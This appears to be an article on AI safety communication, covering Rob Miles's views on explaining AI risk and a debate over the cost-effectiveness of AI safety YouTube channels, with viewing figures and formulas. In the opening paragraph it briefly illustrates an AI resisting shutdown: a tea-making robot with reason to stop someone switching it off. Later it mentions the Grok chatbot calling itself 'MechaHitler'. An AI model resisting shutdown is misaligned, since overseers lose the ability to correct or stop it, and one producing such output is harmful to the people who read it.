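Miles's main rule is that you can simplify a lot but should never say anything false. He thinks the core ideas of AI safety are not complicated, so explaining them is mostly a matter of leaving things out. For example, "a robot that wants to make tea has a reason to stop you from switching it off" is simple and true, while "AI will always fight to stay on" is slightly simpler but false. The rule is harder to follow in conversation, and he told Shapira that interviews make him nervous because he can't write and edit his words first.

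He doubts there is any substitute for practice. He spent a lot of time answering strangers' questions on Reddit, where he learned which parts bored people, where they got lost and what they would ask next. He also repeated advice that had helped him, which was that being good at something feels like everyone else being inexplicably bad at it. He had noticed other people explaining technical ideas badly for no obvious reason, and guessed that explaining them might be his strength.

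An accurate explanation of AI risk can still do harm if people hear only part of it. To explain how AI could cause extinction, you first have to explain that it could be extremely powerful, and Miles said some people stop listening at that point, get excited and try to build it faster. He compared the problem to that of a physicist in the 1930s who is the first to realise that nuclear bombs are possible and finds it hard to warn anyone without also giving them the idea.

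Miles didn't offer a solution, but he approved of putting the most important part of the message in the title, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares did with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This helps a little, because someone who reads only the title still gets the warning. He found the slogan "Pause AI" too simple because he wants to pause only some AI, and he said his own protest sign would be mostly footnote.

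### Calm and the "missing mood"

Shapira thought something was wrong with how people in AI safety, himself included, talk about extinction. They conclude that it is uncomfortably likely and then discuss it in the tone they would use for any interesting research paper. He called this the "missing mood".

Miles partly agreed. He was surprised that more people weren't screaming and shouting, and he thought somebody should, though not him. He doesn't feel emotions very strongly, and when he tried to take in the danger emotionally a couple of years earlier, he found it paralysing. He didn't want anyone to conclude from his calm that everything was fine.

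He also had a practical reason to stay calm: he thought many of his listeners would have ignored him if he had screamed, because it's easier to dismiss someone who is screaming than someone who is calmly laying out the facts. He compared himself, with some embarrassment, to the captain of the Titanic, whose passengers should get into the lifeboats whether or not he is crying. Shapira replied that airlines seem to train flight attendants to yell during an evacuation. Neither comparison fits very well, because passengers already accept that the crew knows more than they do, while most people who come across a YouTube video don't assume that about the presenter.

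Miles called it cowardice to hide your views to be taken seriously. He therefore advises communicators to use whatever tone suits them but to be blunt about what they believe. He would like a wide range of communicators, including some who shout, so he can disagree with them when they exaggerate and agree when they don't.

### Measuring attention per dollar

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025), Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch tried to work out which channels give donors the most for their money. Chen works at Manifund, which funds charitable projects, and Abramovitch helps choose its grants. They based their approach on that of GiveWell, which estimates how much good different charities do per dollar.

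Abramovitch collected the number of views and the length of each video from YouTube. He assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video, unless the creator sent him better data. He also asked creators what they had spent, counted their unpaid time as a cost, and subtracted any income from advertising and sponsors. He then multiplied the viewing time by three ratings:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message) ÷ cost

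| Rating | What it measures | Usual range | Miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience quality | How valuable the viewers are to reach, compared with a random person anywhere in the world | 0.1 to 100 | 12 |
| Fidelity | How important the message is and how well viewers receive it, compared with an average Miles video | 0.01 to 10 | 1 |
| Alignment of message | How close the message is to the one the rater most wants to spread | −1 to 1 | 1 |

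"Alignment" here depends entirely on the rater's own opinions and is unrelated to AI alignment. A negative rating means that every extra minute of viewing does harm. Shapira, who thinks most people worried about AI should stay out of AI companies, would presumably rate Miles's careers video lower than Abramovitch would.

Miles's fidelity rating is 1 by definition, because Abramovitch chose his videos as the standard for everyone else's, so it isn't evidence that Miles explains things well. One reader suggested using Anthropic's videos as the standard instead. If Abramovitch did this consistently, all the scores would change in the same proportion and the ranking would stay the same.

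The study estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for Miles. Abramovitch found records of about $300,000 in grants over three years, but Miles had been making videos for about ten, so Abramovitch assumed a cost of $100,000 a year, or $1 million in total. That gives 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar, which put Miles around seventh of the ten channels. Multiplying by 12 gives about 379, which moves Miles into the upper half of the table and exceeds the 150 to 300 that Abramovitch considered typical of good channels. Abramovitch named AI Species and Cognitive Revolution as the most cost-effective channels. Both earn money from their videos.

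Even the unadjusted figure is fairly good. Abramovitch estimates that a dollar spent on YouTube advertising for existing videos buys about 8 viewer-minutes, and that a dollar spent paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10.

### What Miles's own figures change

After the study came out, Miles replied with his own figure for his channel's total watch time, 773,130 hours (46.4 million minutes), which was about 50% more than the study had estimated. If Abramovitch's other inputs were right, the average viewer watched about 48% of a video, not 33%. This is some of the best evidence for Miles's claim that communicators don't need to simplify so much, since his viewers evidently stayed for much of the detail.

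Miles also pointed out that the study left out his appearances on Computerphile, which he estimated at another 97.3 million minutes. He thought he had received only about $300,000 in total. Chen replied that the $1 million was also meant to count the value of Miles's time, including the years when he paid for the work himself.

The results, before any adjustment for quality, are:

| Viewing counted | Minutes per dollar if the cost was $1 million | Minutes per dollar if it was $300,000 |
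|---|---|---|
| The study's estimate for his channel | 32 | 105 |
| Miles's figure for his channel | 46 | 155 |
| His channel and Computerphile | 144 | 479 |

The highest figure is about fifteen times the lowest. The fairest is probably 46, because it uses real viewing data and includes his time. Adding Computerphile credits him with a large audience that he did reach, but somebody else filmed and edited those videos, and the table doesn't include the cost of that work.

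These figures are all averages over past spending, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar would do, as Abramovitch acknowledged. The difference matters more for Miles than for most creators, because his long gaps between videos may have had little to do with money. However, Miles said in his reply that he clearly should have been spending more.

### Is his audience worth twelve times as much?

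Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched or liked. He said all of them named Miles first, and three told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. The answers surprised him because other channels had more views, and they led him to add the rating for audience quality. He thought the rating of 12 was, if anything, too low.

He had messaged four of the 50, who were acquaintances working in AI safety. He met the others at Mox, a venue connected to Manifund, and at a social event called Taco Tuesday. He acknowledged that this biased the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety.

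The bias is serious because the rating depends on how many of Miles's viewers are, or might become, useful to the field. The survey suggests only that people close to the field have usually heard of him. Most AI researchers have probably seen *The Terminator*, but that doesn't make its average viewer a promising recruit. Trazzi made much the same objection, and added in a comment on the study that people think of Miles first largely because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and is one of the few who show their faces.

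Another reader thought it was bold to value one channel's views at more than ten times another's. Abramovitch replied that he had scored Miles's viewers at 12 relative to a random person in the world, not to the viewers of other channels. Average income in the United States is about seven times the world average, so if income is a rough guide to influence, an ordinary American audience would score about 7. Miles's viewers are also unusually technical, and many came from Computerphile.

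This is a reasonable defence of the 12, but it doesn't address the comparison between channels. Abramovitch gave Rational Animations, whose films Miles narrates, an audience rating of only 4. Its viewers also have internet access and free time, and many presumably live in rich countries, so the threefold difference still needs explaining. The technical audience from Computerphile may justify some of it, but the survey adds little.

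Advertising rates would be a more objective guide, since advertisers pay more to reach some audiences than others. But these rates reflect how much viewers can spend, and Abramovitch said he would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a property developer in Miami.

Three people who changed careers are still evidence that the videos can have that effect. Pour likewise wrote that Miles had educated thousands of people, including many who now work on AI policy, advocacy and research. Neither he nor Abramovitch could say how many of them would have found the subject anyway.

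### Counting what viewers do

Trazzi had a personal interest in the argument, because Abramovitch had rated the overall quality of his YouTube channel at 0.2, while Trazzi's own estimate was 2.7. He pointed out that his second most watched video was an interview with Miles, yet the study valued his content at one sixtieth of Miles's. The 0.2 was an average for the whole channel, so it didn't have to match the quality of that video. But two people who know the field well disagreed by a factor of more than thirteen, which makes the rankings hard to rely on.

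Trazzi's longer response, *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, keeps the three quality ratings but drops viewer-minutes. One reason is that the hundredth minute probably affects a viewer much less than the first. He took this objection from another commenter, Michael Dickens. Abramovitch had answered it by asking when anyone had last acted on a video of less than a minute. Trazzi thought this reply showed the problem with counting minutes, because if the aim is to get people to act, the formula should count actions.

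His main example was Siliconversations, a small channel that wasn't in the study. In May 2025 it released a video about how quickly viewers could email their political representatives about AI risk, using a tool made by the campaign group ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. Rational Animations also made a video with ControlAI, which got 1.4 million views but, as far as Trazzi could learn from the people involved, led to far fewer emails, or less than one for every 700 views. Trazzi thinks this is because Siliconversations talked about sending the email throughout, while a typical video discusses AI risk in general and leaves a link underneath.

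Trazzi therefore proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks, by a rating for how neglected that kind of video is, and by a rating for originality. His example of originality was *Writing Doom*, a short film that Suzy Shepherd wrote herself and, he believed, made for less than $20,000. It has about 500,000 views. He expected it to do more to change someone's mind than another video about a scenario they had already seen explained several times.

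Counting actions is an improvement, but multiplying the response rate by audience quality and fidelity may count the same thing twice, because the response rate already depends partly on who is watching and how well they understood the message. The formula would also give a score of zero to a video that doesn't ask for anything, even if it started somebody on a career in AI safety. Trazzi recognised that such a career change might take years and that counting immediate responses could be short-sighted. He also thought it made little sense to rank technical explainers like Miles's against podcasts or short clips, because people often need to meet an argument several times, in different forms, before they understand it.

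Sending an email also takes only a few seconds. It shows that the video persuaded someone to act, but not that they understood the problem or that a politician read the email.

### AI in Context

In December 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published unusually detailed figures for the first two long videos on its YouTube channel, AI in Context. One retells AI 2027, a scenario in which AI development soon gets out of control. The other is about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler".

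| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |

The team had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. The second video cost slightly more but got less than a third as many views as the first, so even skilled producers can't predict very well how much an hour of attention will cost.

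The study's original figures give a cost of about $1.90 per hour of viewing on Miles's channel. With his own viewing data, this falls to $1.29, and if grants were the only cost, it falls to $0.39, the same as for the MechaHitler video. AI in Context probably got attention more cheaply, but its figures come from two successful videos, while Miles's cover a decade of work, including less successful videos.

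80,000 Hours also estimated that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and are probably less engaged than readers, but they are also less likely to have found the organisation some other way. On these estimates, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between $0.33 and $33 for the first video, and between $1.17 and $117 for the second. 80,000 Hours considered even the worst case cheap compared with some of its other programmes.

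The range is so wide because nobody knows what the viewers did afterwards. About 97% of the people who rated the AI 2027 video liked it, but 80,000 Hours said it had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour.

Surveys can at least measure belief. The Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about existential risks, has surveyed people about AI before and after they read or watched something, mostly traditional media but also some YouTube videos. According to its founder, an average of 22% came to see AI as an existential risk and still did when asked again later. That's a large effect, though survey participants probably pay more attention than someone who clicks on a video and leaves a third of the way through.

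80,000 Hours also wanted its viewers to do something with what they had learned, but wasn't sure what. Miles had the same problem in 2021, when he told Greenberg that many people enjoyed his videos and wanted to do more, but saw no obvious next step and went on with their lives. The Discord server was his first attempt to give them one. His 2025 careers video is more direct. Its description links to 80,000 Hours' career advice, and Trazzi suggested that the organisation check whether more people had come to it since the video's release.
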